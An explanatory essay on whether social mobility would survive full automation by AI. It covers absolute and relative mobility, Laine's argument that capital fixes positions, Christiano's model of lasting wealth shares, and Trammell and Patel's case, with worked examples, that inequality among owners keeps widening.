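# Social classes and social mobility after transformative AI

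## The question and the concepts it needs

The question of social mobility after transformative AI is who could still rise or fall in society once machines do nearly all the work people are now paid to do. Rosa, a hypothetical delivery driver, lost her job to self-driving vans. She had no savings then and owns nothing that brings in money now. Nobody expects her to work or would pay her for it. A monthly payment from the state covers a good flat, excellent medical care and as much travel as she likes, and everyone she knows lives at least as well. A few families own the machines, data centres and land, and they live far better still.

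Has this society gone wrong? And could Rosa's grandchildren ever join the owning families? Some writers on AI think a world like hers is about the best humanity can realistically hope for. Others put it in the same category as extinction, and others doubt it would last long. They disagree partly about facts nobody knows yet, such as whether old fortunes would survive the change. But much of the disagreement comes from the words "inequality", "mobility" and "catastrophe", which each cover several things that are less closely linked in Rosa's world than they are today.

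The transition is the period in which AI and robots become able to do nearly all paid work. Full automation is the state that follows, when production no longer requires human labour. Rosa lost her job during the transition, and her grandchildren would grow up under full automation.

### Ranks, and movement between them

Stratification means a lasting division of society into ranks that differ in wealth, power or standing. In a class society, people are born with advantages or disadvantages, but they can leave the rank they grew up in by earning money, studying, marrying or going bankrupt. A caste society is more rigid, because law or custom keeps people in their parents' rank whatever they do.

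Rosa's society is hard to classify. Her grandchildren can legally buy shares in a data centre, but they have very little money to buy them with. It is legally a class society, but it may function as a caste society, depending on how much mobility remains once nobody can move up by working.

Movement itself has two meanings. Absolute mobility is about whether people become better off than their parents or their earlier selves, whatever happens to their rank. Relative mobility is about whether they can change their rank compared with others, or with the rank their parents held. A society can have plenty of the first and none of the second. Take four households and three possible futures for their children, with incomes in thousands of dollars a year:

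| Household | Parents | Children, same order | Children, reshuffled | Children, same order and wider gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 10 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Tom | 20 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Ines | 30 | 300 | 400 | 900 |
| Karl | 40 | 400 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Intergenerational elasticity | | 1 | about 0 | 2 |

Absolute mobility is high in all three futures, because every child is at least five times as rich as their parents. People change rank only in the reshuffled future. In the "same order" future, Rosa's child is ten times as rich as Rosa but still ranks last.

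The two bottom rows hold the standard measures. The Gini coefficient describes how unequal incomes (or fortunes) are at one moment. It is the average gap between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For the four parents, the average gap is 12.5 and the average income is 25, which gives a Gini of 0.25. At the high end, the economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *READING: Gunnar Myrdal*, puts South Africa at around 0.63, with the richest tenth taking about 70 percent of income before tax. The Gini is the same for the children who kept their parents' order and for those who swapped places, so a low Gini is not evidence that people can move.

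The intergenerational elasticity fills that gap. It expresses how much of a parent's advantage or disadvantage a child keeps on average. Economists estimate it by fitting a line to the logarithms of parents' and children's incomes:

ln(child's income) = a + β × ln(parent's income) + everything else

The slope β is the elasticity. Suppose it is 0.5, and Rosa has half the typical income. Her child can expect about 71 percent of the typical income (one half to the power 0.5) and her grandchild, if the same rate holds, about 84 percent, so the family moves back towards the typical income. If β is 1, her child and every later generation can expect half the typical income. In a 2013 comparison of rich countries, the economist Miles Corak put β at about 0.15 for Denmark and 0.47 for the United States.

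The elasticity depends both on how firmly families keep their order and on whether the distances between them grow, which matters more for the AI debate than for ordinary labour economics. In the last column of the table, no family changed rank, but the elasticity is 2 because the families at the top pulled further ahead, giving their children larger advantages than they had themselves. An elasticity of 1, which describes a society where ranks and distances both stay the same, is therefore not the worst case.

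Both numbers also measure only money, though ranks can differ in power and standing too. Most estimates of the elasticity use earnings. Under full automation there would be hardly any earnings to compare, so the estimates would have to use wealth or the income from it.

### Why wages have been the way up

In this debate, capital means everything productive other than human labour, such as machines, data centres, buildings and software. It also includes claims on these assets, such as company shares. Labour is the work people do. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital instead of to workers.

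*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, a 2014 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is the source of much of this debate. Christiano estimated that someone who holds 1 percent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 percent of world output, because most output goes to wages. This implies a capital share of around 30 percent, meaning that of every $100 of output, $30 goes to owners of capital and $70 to workers.

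Those $70 have made it possible to rise from nothing. A person born without property still has the capacity to work. That capacity cannot be passed on like property, and how much of it a person has is only loosely related to what their parents owned. Employers pay for it because they need it, and anyone who earns more than they spend can put the difference into a house, a business, a pension or a child's education. Wages also hold the rich back, because an owner of 1 percent of all capital who cannot also capture 1 percent of all wages will slowly lose ground as the economy grows, unless he saves a great deal.

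Full automation would take away both halves of this. The owner of 1 percent of the world's capital would also own about 1 percent of the machines that do the work, and would collect the income from them. Rosa would have only what others chose, or were legally required, to give her. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe this as the case of people who enter the period after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the board) with little in savings and cannot support themselves. They also describe a milder case, which is easy to overlook, in which many well-paid jobs might survive but inequality could still increase greatly if the capital share rose far enough.

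Policy proposals differ in how much they assume people can still move up through wages. In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, Girishankar (2026) wants the American government to offer the middle class a "wages-to-wealth ladder", with help for retraining, changing jobs and starting businesses. This fairly describes how people have moved up until now, and the ladder could matter a lot during a long transition. Under full automation, though, people would have no wages to turn into wealth.

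### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" has a much narrower meaning in this literature than in everyday use. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. A war that killed a billion people would fall outside the definition if civilisation later recovered.

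Bostrom divided these outcomes into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, a state in which humanity has roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature it could ever attain. In human extinction, people die out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, they survive but never reach it. In flawed realization, they reach it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, they reach it with good prospects but then ruin those prospects.

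Rosa's society has survived and has superb technology, so if it belongs anywhere on this list, it belongs under flawed realization. The nearest equivalent in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation stays intact but locks itself into a terrible form with little or nothing of value. Ord wrote that a small group may impose the dystopia on everyone else, or most people may mistakenly want it, or nobody may want it but nobody can escape because each person's sensible choices keep it in place. A class order based on ownership and markets could be of this last kind.

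Both definitions require an outcome to be permanent and the loss to be enormous. Plenty of bad societies have involved enormous loss, or come near it, without being permanent. Early industrial England was grim for most of its inhabitants, but their descendants' lives improved. A permanent outcome without an enormous loss is less familiar. If ranks froze for good but people in every rank still lived long, free and interesting lives, something of value would be gone forever, but it would be odd to say that nearly everything was. Such a future would be neither doom nor utopia, and Bostrom's four classes don't cover it because they classify only disasters.

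Much of the argument about AI and class concerns whether Rosa's world belongs in this middle region. People who think human potential consists mainly of welfare will be inclined to put it there. Those who think it consists largely of freedom from other people's power, or who have in mind the galaxies that the owning families might later divide among themselves, may find the loss large enough to meet Bostrom's standard. Christiano borrowed Bostrom's vocabulary in 2014 to warn that the world might end in a "whimper" instead of a "bang", but he worried most about influence passing to machines with alien values. That is a separate worry from some humans permanently owning more than others, and a person can hold either without the other.

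### From Myrdal's underclass to AI 2040

Rosa's position is popularly called the permanent underclass. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s. By DeLong's account, Myrdal saw machines on farms and in factories destroying demand for unskilled work while increasing demand for educated workers, and he expected a growing group to drop out of the economy altogether. In 1964 Tom Kahn, an American labour and civil-rights activist, applied the word to the long-term unemployed because their joblessness seemed permanent, as Robert Aponte recounts in a survey of the term's definitions.

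Myrdal's forecast failed quickly. The decade after his book brought some of the strongest growth in modern American history, and unemployment fell sharply. That is a good reason to be wary of the next forecast of this kind, but it does not refute that forecast. Workers in the 1960s were rescued by new demand for their labour, and Myrdal's own remedies, education and retraining, relied on such demand too, whereas full automation by definition means that this demand does not return.

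The word "underclass" originally described the victims of economic change. In the American debate that City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* recalls, it came to mean poor people who lived on welfare although they were able to work, and so became a judgement on their conduct. The sociologist Herbert Gans objected to this use. In *From 'Underclass' to 'Undercaste'* (1993), he asked which victims of the post-industrial economy get the label, who gives it to them, and which ones escape the stigma.

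The AI debate did not use the phrase at first. Christiano suggested in a May 2014 essay that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI might last for a very long time. In December 2024, Rudolf Laine argued that capital would by default matter more than ever once AI could replace labour, and that ambitious people without capital would lose their chance to rise.

The phrase "permanent underclass" caught on in Silicon Valley during 2025, half as a joke. Kyle Chayka reported on it in *The New Yorker* that October, quoting an X account that told readers they had two years to start a podcast if they hoped to escape. He described a real dread of an "A.I. caste system" behind the humour. According to *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* (2026), an analysis by the social media tracking company Pulsar, the phrase had appeared occasionally in discussions of inequality before Chayka's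 article, with no particular link to AI. Within about a week of his article, The Guardian's *AI Might Be Creating a 'Permanent Underclass'* (2025) disputed that AI's advance was inevitable.

By the following spring the phrase had reached national politics. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay for *The New York Times*, Jasmine Sun (2026) described the theory behind it. According to this theory, people have a limited time to build wealth before machines can fully replace them, after which everyone stays in their class, the rich with their machines and the rest on meagre welfare. Sun noted that most economists and AI experts do not expect this, though many people inside the industry told her they saw some truth in it. In June Senator Elizabeth Warren promised to prevent a permanent underclass through proposals including a wealth tax and a tax on data centres.

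Sun's summary combines the claim that most people will be poor with the claim that they will be stuck in their social position. Rosa's case shows that these are separate. A generous enough state payment would end the poverty without making it any easier for people to change their position.

The more theoretical debate has increasingly focused on the second. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that, once labour no longer mattered, inequality would keep growing among the owners of capital. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a recommended path to superintelligence whose epilogue accepts lasting inequality in an immensely rich world. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply posted soon afterwards on the forum LessWrong, argued that a permanent underclass would be very bad even if the property of the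 poor stayed perfectly safe.

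## The view that wealth at the transition fixes everyone's place

Many people who expect very capable AI also expect money to stop mattering once it arrives. Rudolf Laine argued the opposite in *Capital, AGI, and human ambition* (December 2024). His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI comes to do nearly all the work that now earns people a wage, and does it better, faster or more cheaply. Capital can then replace labour almost everywhere.
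2. Money can therefore buy talent directly, which it struggles to do today.
3. The routes by which people without money have reached great wealth or influence close, or at least become much narrower.
4. Nobody deliberately levels fortunes, either within countries or between them.
5. So people who hold significant capital when this kind of AI arrives keep a permanent advantage, and everyone else can do little to change their position relative to them.

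Poverty is not the main worry in this view. Laine imagined American billionaires giving 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. That 1 percent would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth once their wealth had doubled 16 times, growing about 65,000-fold. If their wealth doubled every three months, this would take four years.

Laine also expects money to survive. Even enormous abundance is finite, so people will still have to divide it, and there will be prices wherever many parties trade. He makes an exception for a world where a single AI system plans the whole economy.

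### Why money would buy talent

A rich person today can easily buy a factory but finds it surprisingly hard to turn money into first-rate work. Laine's main example was the rocket industry. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he started Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and, by Laine's account, had much less money for most of its history, yet it left Blue Origin far behind. One reader objected that SpaceX had never been the poorer company, and Drago and Laine (2025) left the example out when they reworked the essay for a longer series, *The Intelligence Curse*. The general point doesn't depend on this example, since venture capitalists routinely give large sums to a few founders because they expect them to beat much richer companies.

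Laine gave three reasons why talent is hard to buy. Buyers who lack talent in a field can't easily recognise it in others, so they often hire the wrong people. Very talented people are also rare, especially if the buyer insists on credentials. And many of them don't want to be hired, because they care more about their own artistic vision or company than a salary.

Copying solves the problem of rarity. Once an AI system can do the work of a star researcher, anyone who can pay for the computing power can run another copy, and competition between copies pushes down the price of the work. Judging talent stays hard, as Laine admitted, because AI systems are also difficult to evaluate. But a buyer only has to find one good system, or follow someone else who has, instead of choosing among thousands of unproven people. Reluctance disappears because companies build AI systems to do whatever work customers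 ask for, within the limits of their safety training, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics will also check dull computer code.

This argument depends on the companies with the best systems selling access to them. If they kept those systems for themselves, an ordinary fortune would buy only second-rate talent, and the permanent advantage would go to a much smaller group than people with capital.

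### The routes to outlier success

Laine uses "outlier success" to describe people who start without money or power and gain a great deal of either. Founding a company is now the usual route for ambitious young people with technical skills, and AI has so far made it easier by letting small teams do more. This could continue as long as AI remains a tool that needs a person to direct it. Laine thinks strong enough AI will probably make founders unnecessary, since a venture fund could invest directly in hundreds of start-ups run by AI. He expected human achievement in the hard sciences to continue for only a few more years, because AI learns fastest where answers are easy to check.

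AI might take somewhat longer to displace people who shape how others see the world. The economist Friedrich Hayek did technical work, but his influence came mostly from a worldview, and people judge worldviews partly on moral grounds. But Laine suspects that great ideologies are powerful partly because few people can produce one, and AI could produce any number of them. Someone who founds a religion would face the same competition, though rising within an existing religion is more like politics.

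Few people have risen to great power through war since Napoleon, because modern armies need a huge industrial base. AI might make this easier again. The leader of a coup would need fewer accomplices if machines did the fighting, although software permissions could also make those machines harder to turn against a government. A rebel with cheap drones might beat an existing army. Laine doubted that either a coup or a rebellion of this kind would bring welcome change.

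He thought politics would probably survive best. Most people want a human to do that job, and politicians decide what the law allows, including what AI may do.

This exception weakens the rest of the argument, because people without capital who win office can tax people who have it. The more open politics stays, the harder it is to assume that large fortunes will survive. Laine expected governments to be too busy courting investors in a race for AI to redistribute wealth, and he noted that large reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But he allowed that people without jobs might spend all their time on politics and build a new movement. The blogger Scott Alexander called government intervention "pretty likely" in his reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs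 because the economy needs them may be less willing to tolerate immortal plutocrats who do no work.

### Three outcomes

Laine described the best case as a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. Income from AI, rather than oil, gives everyone a high standard of living. But people without much capital can no longer affect the wider world, and their ambitions shrink to social and political games among people they know. A family might owe its position to an uncle who worked at OpenAI, much as a feudal family might have owed its position to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field. Rosa's society is close to this case.

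In a worse case, AI trillionaires hold almost unchecked power and form an aristocracy based on what they owned when AI replaced labour. Laine expects the people beneath them to accept this, as most people did under feudalism. The distribution of wealth could be exactly the same as in Norway, and the difference would be whether liberal institutions still prevent the rich from ruling other people.

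In the worst case, humanity dies out, perhaps slowly, as states and companies compete by putting ever more resources into AI and ever fewer into people. This outcome depends more on whether states still have reasons to look after their citizens than on who owns what.

### Christiano's model of lasting shares

Laine's premises explain why newcomers would struggle to rise, but say less about why the existing owners would keep what they have. Christiano had offered a simple model of that ten years earlier. The resources of one period produce the resources of the next, and whoever controls the first lot also controls the second. In symbols, a holder's share of the world's resources changes like this:

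next share = present share × (1 + growth of the holder's resources) / (1 + growth of the world's resources)

The wealth of people who reinvest everything grows at least as fast as the world's, while people who spend part of their income own a shrinking share, until very patient investors hold almost everything. From then on, everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, the fraction equals 1, and the shares stop changing.

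Christiano called this model naive and said it doesn't fit history. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world. He gave four reasons for that, and then argued that human-level AI might reverse each of them:

| Why shares did not last | What might change after human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably pass their values on to the next generation. | Owners may be able to set the values of their machines, which could then set the values of later machines. |
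| Most output goes to wages instead of to owners of capital. | Owners of the machines collect what workers used to earn. |
| States tax or confiscate large fortunes. | Machines may gain political representation, and those that share the holder's values would help to protect the holder's share. |
| Owners die, and their managers have somewhat different values. | A machine with exactly the owner's values could manage the fortune indefinitely. |

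He also considered bad luck. If the world's resources grow by 2 percent a year but accidents destroy 1 percent, everyone's wealth grows more slowly. If one owner's losses become someone else's windfall, the chance to receive such windfalls is itself valuable, and a large owner can buy it in proportion to his wealth.

The four reversals are not equally convincing. The one about wages follows almost directly from full automation. The political one is much more speculative, because machines would have to gain political rights and hold values that reflect those of owners in proportion to each owner's wealth. If only humans vote, Rosa and her neighbours far outnumber the owning families and could again threaten to tax them. Christiano found the whole argument plausible but "very far from certain".

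His model also tracks the share of resources that serves each set of values, instead of each family's wealth. Those shares could stay the same even while families rose and fell. Suppose a founder leaves everything to a machine that pursues her goals forever and gives her grandchildren nothing. Her fortune would still serve her values, but her grandchildren would live on the same state payment as Rosa.

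### What equal returns would freeze

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander spells out a step in the argument that Laine mostly left unstated. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, and all fortunes grow at the same rate. Some economists doubt that returns and saving would be so equal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects the gaps between owners to keep widening.

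Even with equal returns, some people can change their place. Under Christiano's formula, Rosa stays at zero because she has nothing to multiply, but a state payment would give her something to invest. Alexander imagined a payment of $50,000 a year and investments that grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half the payment at the start of that year would have $25 million at the end, while a billionaire's $1 billion would become $1 trillion. The billionaire's fortune would still be 40,000 times the saver's, but the saver would be far richer than neighbours who spent everything and people born later who have only their yearly payment. Alexander suspected that the most interesting inequality might be between generations.

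He also considered the old way fortunes shrink, through division among heirs. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. He doubted this would matter much, because some plutocrats would not divide their fortunes.

### Newcomers, and different kinds of capital

Several readers thought the AI industry was a counterexample to Laine's view. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It owned DeepMind and had its own chips and data centres, a vast collection of scanned books and some of the world's most popular software. Yet one reader argued that when the essay appeared, Google was behind two much younger companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

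Laine answered that big companies lose to small ones largely because they are bad at hiring, promoting and coordinating people. AI workers would reduce all those problems. A giant company could also watch for any new software that made money and copy it immediately, which today would take too much of its employees' time.

The newcomers also had access to capital. OpenAI was worth around $150 billion at the time and had Microsoft's backing. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported that even the smartest approach to superintelligence would need billions of dollars in infrastructure, and that training a single leading model could already cost hundreds of millions. These founders rose through talent, but they had to persuade owners of capital to fund them, and under full automation those owners would not need founders.

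The Google example is therefore weak evidence about life after the transition, but better evidence about the transition itself, when human talent still counts and newcomers can still overtake the rich. If ranks do become fixed, the order may be quite different from today's, with early shareholders of a few AI companies near the top.

Even people who already own assets could end up in very different places. One reader asked Laine to imagine four investors who each put the same sum into a different place: a bank account, a nuclear power company, a maker of nuts and bolts, and a recruitment agency. AI needs electricity, so the power company could become very valuable if it keeps control of its plant. Machines will probably need nuts and bolts. The recruitment agency may have nobody left to recruit. The value of the bank deposit depends on what central banks do, and perhaps on whether AI systems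 keep using existing currencies.

Alexander made similar distinctions in Astral Codex Ten. Bonds pay a fixed sum, so their owners would miss most of a huge boom. Land on Earth should rise in value as the population grows, because nobody can make more of it. A house would presumably gain from the land under it, but robots might make the building cheap to replace. Shares in AI companies are a less certain bet than they look, since IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet. Nvidia's product is essentially the intellectual work of designing chips, which superintelligent AI could also do.

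Another reader predicted that value would shift to whatever limits the spread of AI, such as chip factories, electricity and rare earths, and that "capital" would become a useless category. Laine pointed out that chip factories and power stations are capital. The reader answered that ice-cream trucks are capital too, but owning one means far less than owning a rare-earth refinery. Laine's point is a good defence of the claim that owners as a group will stay ahead of people who own nothing. It gives much weaker support to the claim that each owner will keep his place, since the owner of the recruitment agency could end up next door to Rosa.

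### Whether to save for it

Many readers took the essay as financial advice, which annoyed Laine. He added a note at the top saying that his main point was the declining importance of humans compared with machines. He argued that once people's work no longer matters, society has less reason to care about them, and existing powers become harder to dislodge. In a later review he wrote that he had mainly wanted to discuss power, ambition and society's ability to keep changing. The gap between rich and poor was a smaller part of his case than the essay's reputation suggests.

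Whether classes will freeze is a separate question from whether a particular person should save. One critic thought that money might well exist after AGI but that saving for that time was still a bad plan. AI might escape human control, or a war might come first. The people in charge of AI might tax fortunes away, or reward their favourites regardless of what anyone had saved. Even if the savings survived, a planet might cost what a house costs now, and owning a whole planet is hardly better than owning half of one. Others replied that a larger fortune would still be well worth having if money could buy a longer life, or greater intelligence and energy.

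On one reader's very rough numbers, people who want to use their money for others would do about 100 times as much good by donating it to AI safety now as by saving it to influence the world after the transition. He supposed that an extra $10 billion for AI safety would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by about one percentage point, so $1 million would lower it by about one in a million. He estimated that saving the $1 million would be better only if donating it now lowered the risk by less than about one in 100 million.

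If the class argument is right, small savers have little hope of moving up. With equal returns, someone who enters full automation with $20,000 stays 50,000 times poorer than someone who enters with $1 billion. A better reason for Rosa to have saved is that she would now have some income of her own and not depend entirely on the state's payment.

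## The view that the gap between owners keeps widening

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that wealth will keep growing more unequal among owners long after wages have stopped mattering, because some owners will save more than others and the richest will probably earn more on each dollar. They expect nearly all wealth to end up with people who were among the wealthiest at the transition, or with their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Within that group, those who save most and invest for the very long run would end up with the most.

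The mechanism comes from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) by the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued that the rich save more than the poor and also earn higher returns, because people with large fortunes can hire better managers and choose from more kinds of investment. Between 1980 and 2010, for instance, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Without strong redistribution, inequality then grows from one generation to the next until a war or an heir's overspending interrupts it.

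Readers often reduce the book to the formula r > g. When the return on capital (r) is higher than the growth rate of the economy (g), a fortune grows faster than the economy if its owner reinvests enough of the income. Piketty later wrote that he did not regard r > g as the only or even the primary tool for forecasting inequality. Institutions and political shocks had played a major role in the past, and he thought they probably would again.

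Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Both judgements depend on how easily capital can replace labour.

### How owners can lose by piling up capital

Two carpenters who already have two hammers gain little from a third. An owner who buys more machines raises her own income, but she also makes machines a little less scarce, which lowers what every other owner earns from theirs. If machines are of little use without people to run them, earnings per machine fall faster than the number of machines rises, so owners as a group earn less. Workers gain because each has more equipment to use.

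Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner can profit by digging another one. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms shift between capital and labour when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms then use 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, in which case capital and labour are called gross substitutes, and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, in which case they are called gross complements.

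Economists often work with a production function in which this elasticity never changes (called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution):

Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a sets the weight of capital, and p sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − p). If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, a unit of capital earns a(Y/K)^(1 − p). Multiplying this by K and dividing by Y gives the capital share:

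capital share = aK^p / [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]

Take a = 0.35, start with one unit each of capital and labour, and call the resulting output 100. Then give each worker a hundred times as much capital, with no other change:

| | At the start | Later, if the elasticity is 2 | Later, if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,722 | 153 |
| Capital share | 35% | 84% | 0.5% |
| All wages | 65 | 270 | 152 |
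| All income from capital | 35 | 1,452 | 0.8 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn about 98 percent less from it. They would have stopped investing long before that point. Even if a few families owned all the capital, that would hardly affect incomes, because capital would bring in so little.

With an elasticity of 2, wages have quadrupled, but income from capital has grown about fortyfold, so a person's income now depends mostly on how much capital they own. An elasticity of 1 would leave the capital share at 35 percent however much capital people accumulated.

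### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

Most estimates put the elasticity below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and estimated a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. In the example above, an elasticity in that range would lower the capital share to between 0.2 and 21 percent. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9. After they corrected for publication bias and some questionable methods, the average fell to 0.3.

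Piketty had inferred a higher elasticity from history. In recent decades, capital had grown relative to income in rich countries, and its share of income had risen too. In a reply to critics, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he argued that a high elasticity is the only explanation the standard model allows, but added that he did not believe in that model.

The economist Matthew Rognlie objected in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014) that the inference treats the price of capital as constant, although rising prices were the main reason the value of capital had grown relative to income. If house prices double, the measured value of capital rises even if no one builds a house, so the increase is not evidence of what happens when people accumulate more capital.

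*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) split the capital share by sector and found that the whole increase since 1948 came from housing. All other sectors together made a zero or slightly negative contribution. A rise in housing income is hard to explain by machines replacing workers.

Rognlie also pointed out that the elasticity is lower after depreciation (the value that capital loses each year), which is the measure Piketty's argument depends on. For example, a machine might earn 12 percent of its price a year and lose 6 percent, leaving the owner 6 percent. If accumulation lowers the earnings to 9 percent, the owner keeps 3 percent, so the return falls by a quarter before depreciation but by half after it.

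Some evidence favours Piketty. According to Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution*, the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found an elasticity of substitution above 1, and it stays above 1 after accounting for depreciation when new technology makes capital cheaper. This is a minority result, but it concerns the kind of change that AI might bring.

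Trammell and Patel offer several less direct arguments that capital has not yet been able to replace labour easily. If it had, they reason, it would be a coincidence that capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40 percent for so long. Inventors would also have concentrated on making capital more productive, yet most innovations save labour, which suggests that labour has been the scarce input. And machines could have multiplied more or less on their own, so each improvement could have raised the growth rate permanently, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

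All this evidence comes from a world in which machines needed people at some stage, so it supports the claim that accumulation used to correct itself but is a poor guide to what happens once machines can do everything. Trammell and Patel use the same evidence to argue that the more wrong Piketty was about the past, the more will change when his assumption comes true.

There is little sign of the change yet. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a set of indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that Trammell helps to produce, showed the American capital share still rising in July 2026, but it had been rising for years before recent AI. A better test is how much of a dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. That share would approach 100 percent if machines could build machines unaided. Trammell has put it at about 50 percent,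 and the Stanford series for it was flat or falling slightly.

### Who owns capital at the start

As the capital share approaches 100 percent, the distribution of income comes to match the distribution of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is uncertain. They first gave 0.83, from a 2023 UBS report, and lowered it in January 2026 after the report had disappeared from the web. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka still used the revised figure in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026). About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

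If everyone held the same mixture of assets, full automation would raise the income Gini to around 0.75. But poorer people tend to own the wrong kinds of capital. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans held 54 percent of household-owned public shares, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the poorer half held 1 percent. This implies a Gini for share ownership of about 0.9 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, and the true figure is probably well above that, since 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022. Ownership of private start-ups is typically even more concentrated.

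The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, usually a home or part of one. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to gain value from automation, because it plays no part in making or running computers, robots or power stations, and it isn't a luxury that the very rich will compete for, as they might for the world's most beautiful beach.

A homeowner might gain little from the land, because land on its own is cheap. The price of a typical American house, $411,000 when they wrote, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's price pays for the building, which ages, or, in a city, for being close to other people, which would matter less for production if machines did the work. Someone in Rosa's position who owned a small house at the transition would still have a place to live, but she might fall far down the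 ranking of owners.

### Four conditions for a stable gap

Inequality could rise to a high level and then stop. Trammell and Patel name four conditions for this:

1. Everyone pays the same tax rate.
2. Nobody's wealth suffers a shock.
3. Everyone saves the same share of their income.
4. Everyone earns the same return.

The income Gini might then settle at about 0.95, far above South Africa's 0.63, the highest on record for any country. Growiec and colleagues similarly assume in their model that inequality within each kind of property stays constant. Incomes in that model become more unequal because the capital share rises, and they stop becoming more unequal when the share can rise no further.

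Trammell and Patel grant the first two conditions for the sake of argument and expect the other two to fail. When all income comes from capital, a fortune grows each year by the return multiplied by the share of income its owner saves. Suppose two people earn 30 percent a year, and one saves 90 percent of her income while the other saves 80 percent. Their fortunes grow by 27 and 24 percent. The ratio between them changes like this:

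ratio after t years = starting ratio × (1.27/1.24)^t

The ratio between the two fortunes doubles about every 29 years, or roughly once a generation. If the thriftier family starts out 1,000 times as rich as the other, it will be 2,000 times as rich a generation later, which is an intergenerational wealth elasticity of about 1.1. At a 5 percent return, the same difference in saving would take nearly 145 years to double the ratio. Fast growth speeds up the divergence, but it also makes the less thrifty family 24 percent richer every year.

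Studies have found that the rich save more than the poor today. Lower spending on necessities is probably not the main reason, since the pattern continues all the way up the income scale. But the argument doesn't require today's rich to be thrifty, because, as in Christiano's model, the most persistent savers will eventually be among the richest, whoever starts out rich.

Owners can therefore change places, but very slowly. If the thrifty person in the example starts with a thousandth of the other's fortune, she catches up after about 289 years.

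Higher returns for the rich would prevent much of that movement. If the person who saves 90 percent is also the richer one, and earns a 33 percent return while the other earns 30 percent, the ratio doubles about every 15 years instead of every 29.

### Access to the fastest-growing firms

Many large investors earn higher returns than small ones because some investments have fixed costs. Suppose it costs $1 million to investigate a promising start-up properly. For a fund investing $1 billion, that is 0.1 percent of its money. Someone with $20,000 can't pay for the investigation and would be foolish to invest without it.

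A good part of economic growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. Most of these firms are still private as they expand, so the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors. When Trammell and Patel wrote, the sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but an ordinary American could not do so through a pension account.

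Founders have so far helped change how people rank by wealth. They capture part of the growth that would otherwise go to people who were already rich, though their fortunes also increase inequality within their own generation. If AI makes founders unnecessary, as Laine expects, their share of growth will go to the owners of the machines.

Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent by 2025. Economists mostly attribute the rise to the growing importance of technology and other intangible assets. Outsiders find such assets hard to value, and a firm that publishes the details may lose its advantage. A small investor on the stock market will therefore pay less for such a firm than a large investor who can examine it privately. Extreme inequality could reinforce the trend, because firms list their shares to reach more investors and would have little reason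 to do so if a few people held nearly all the money.

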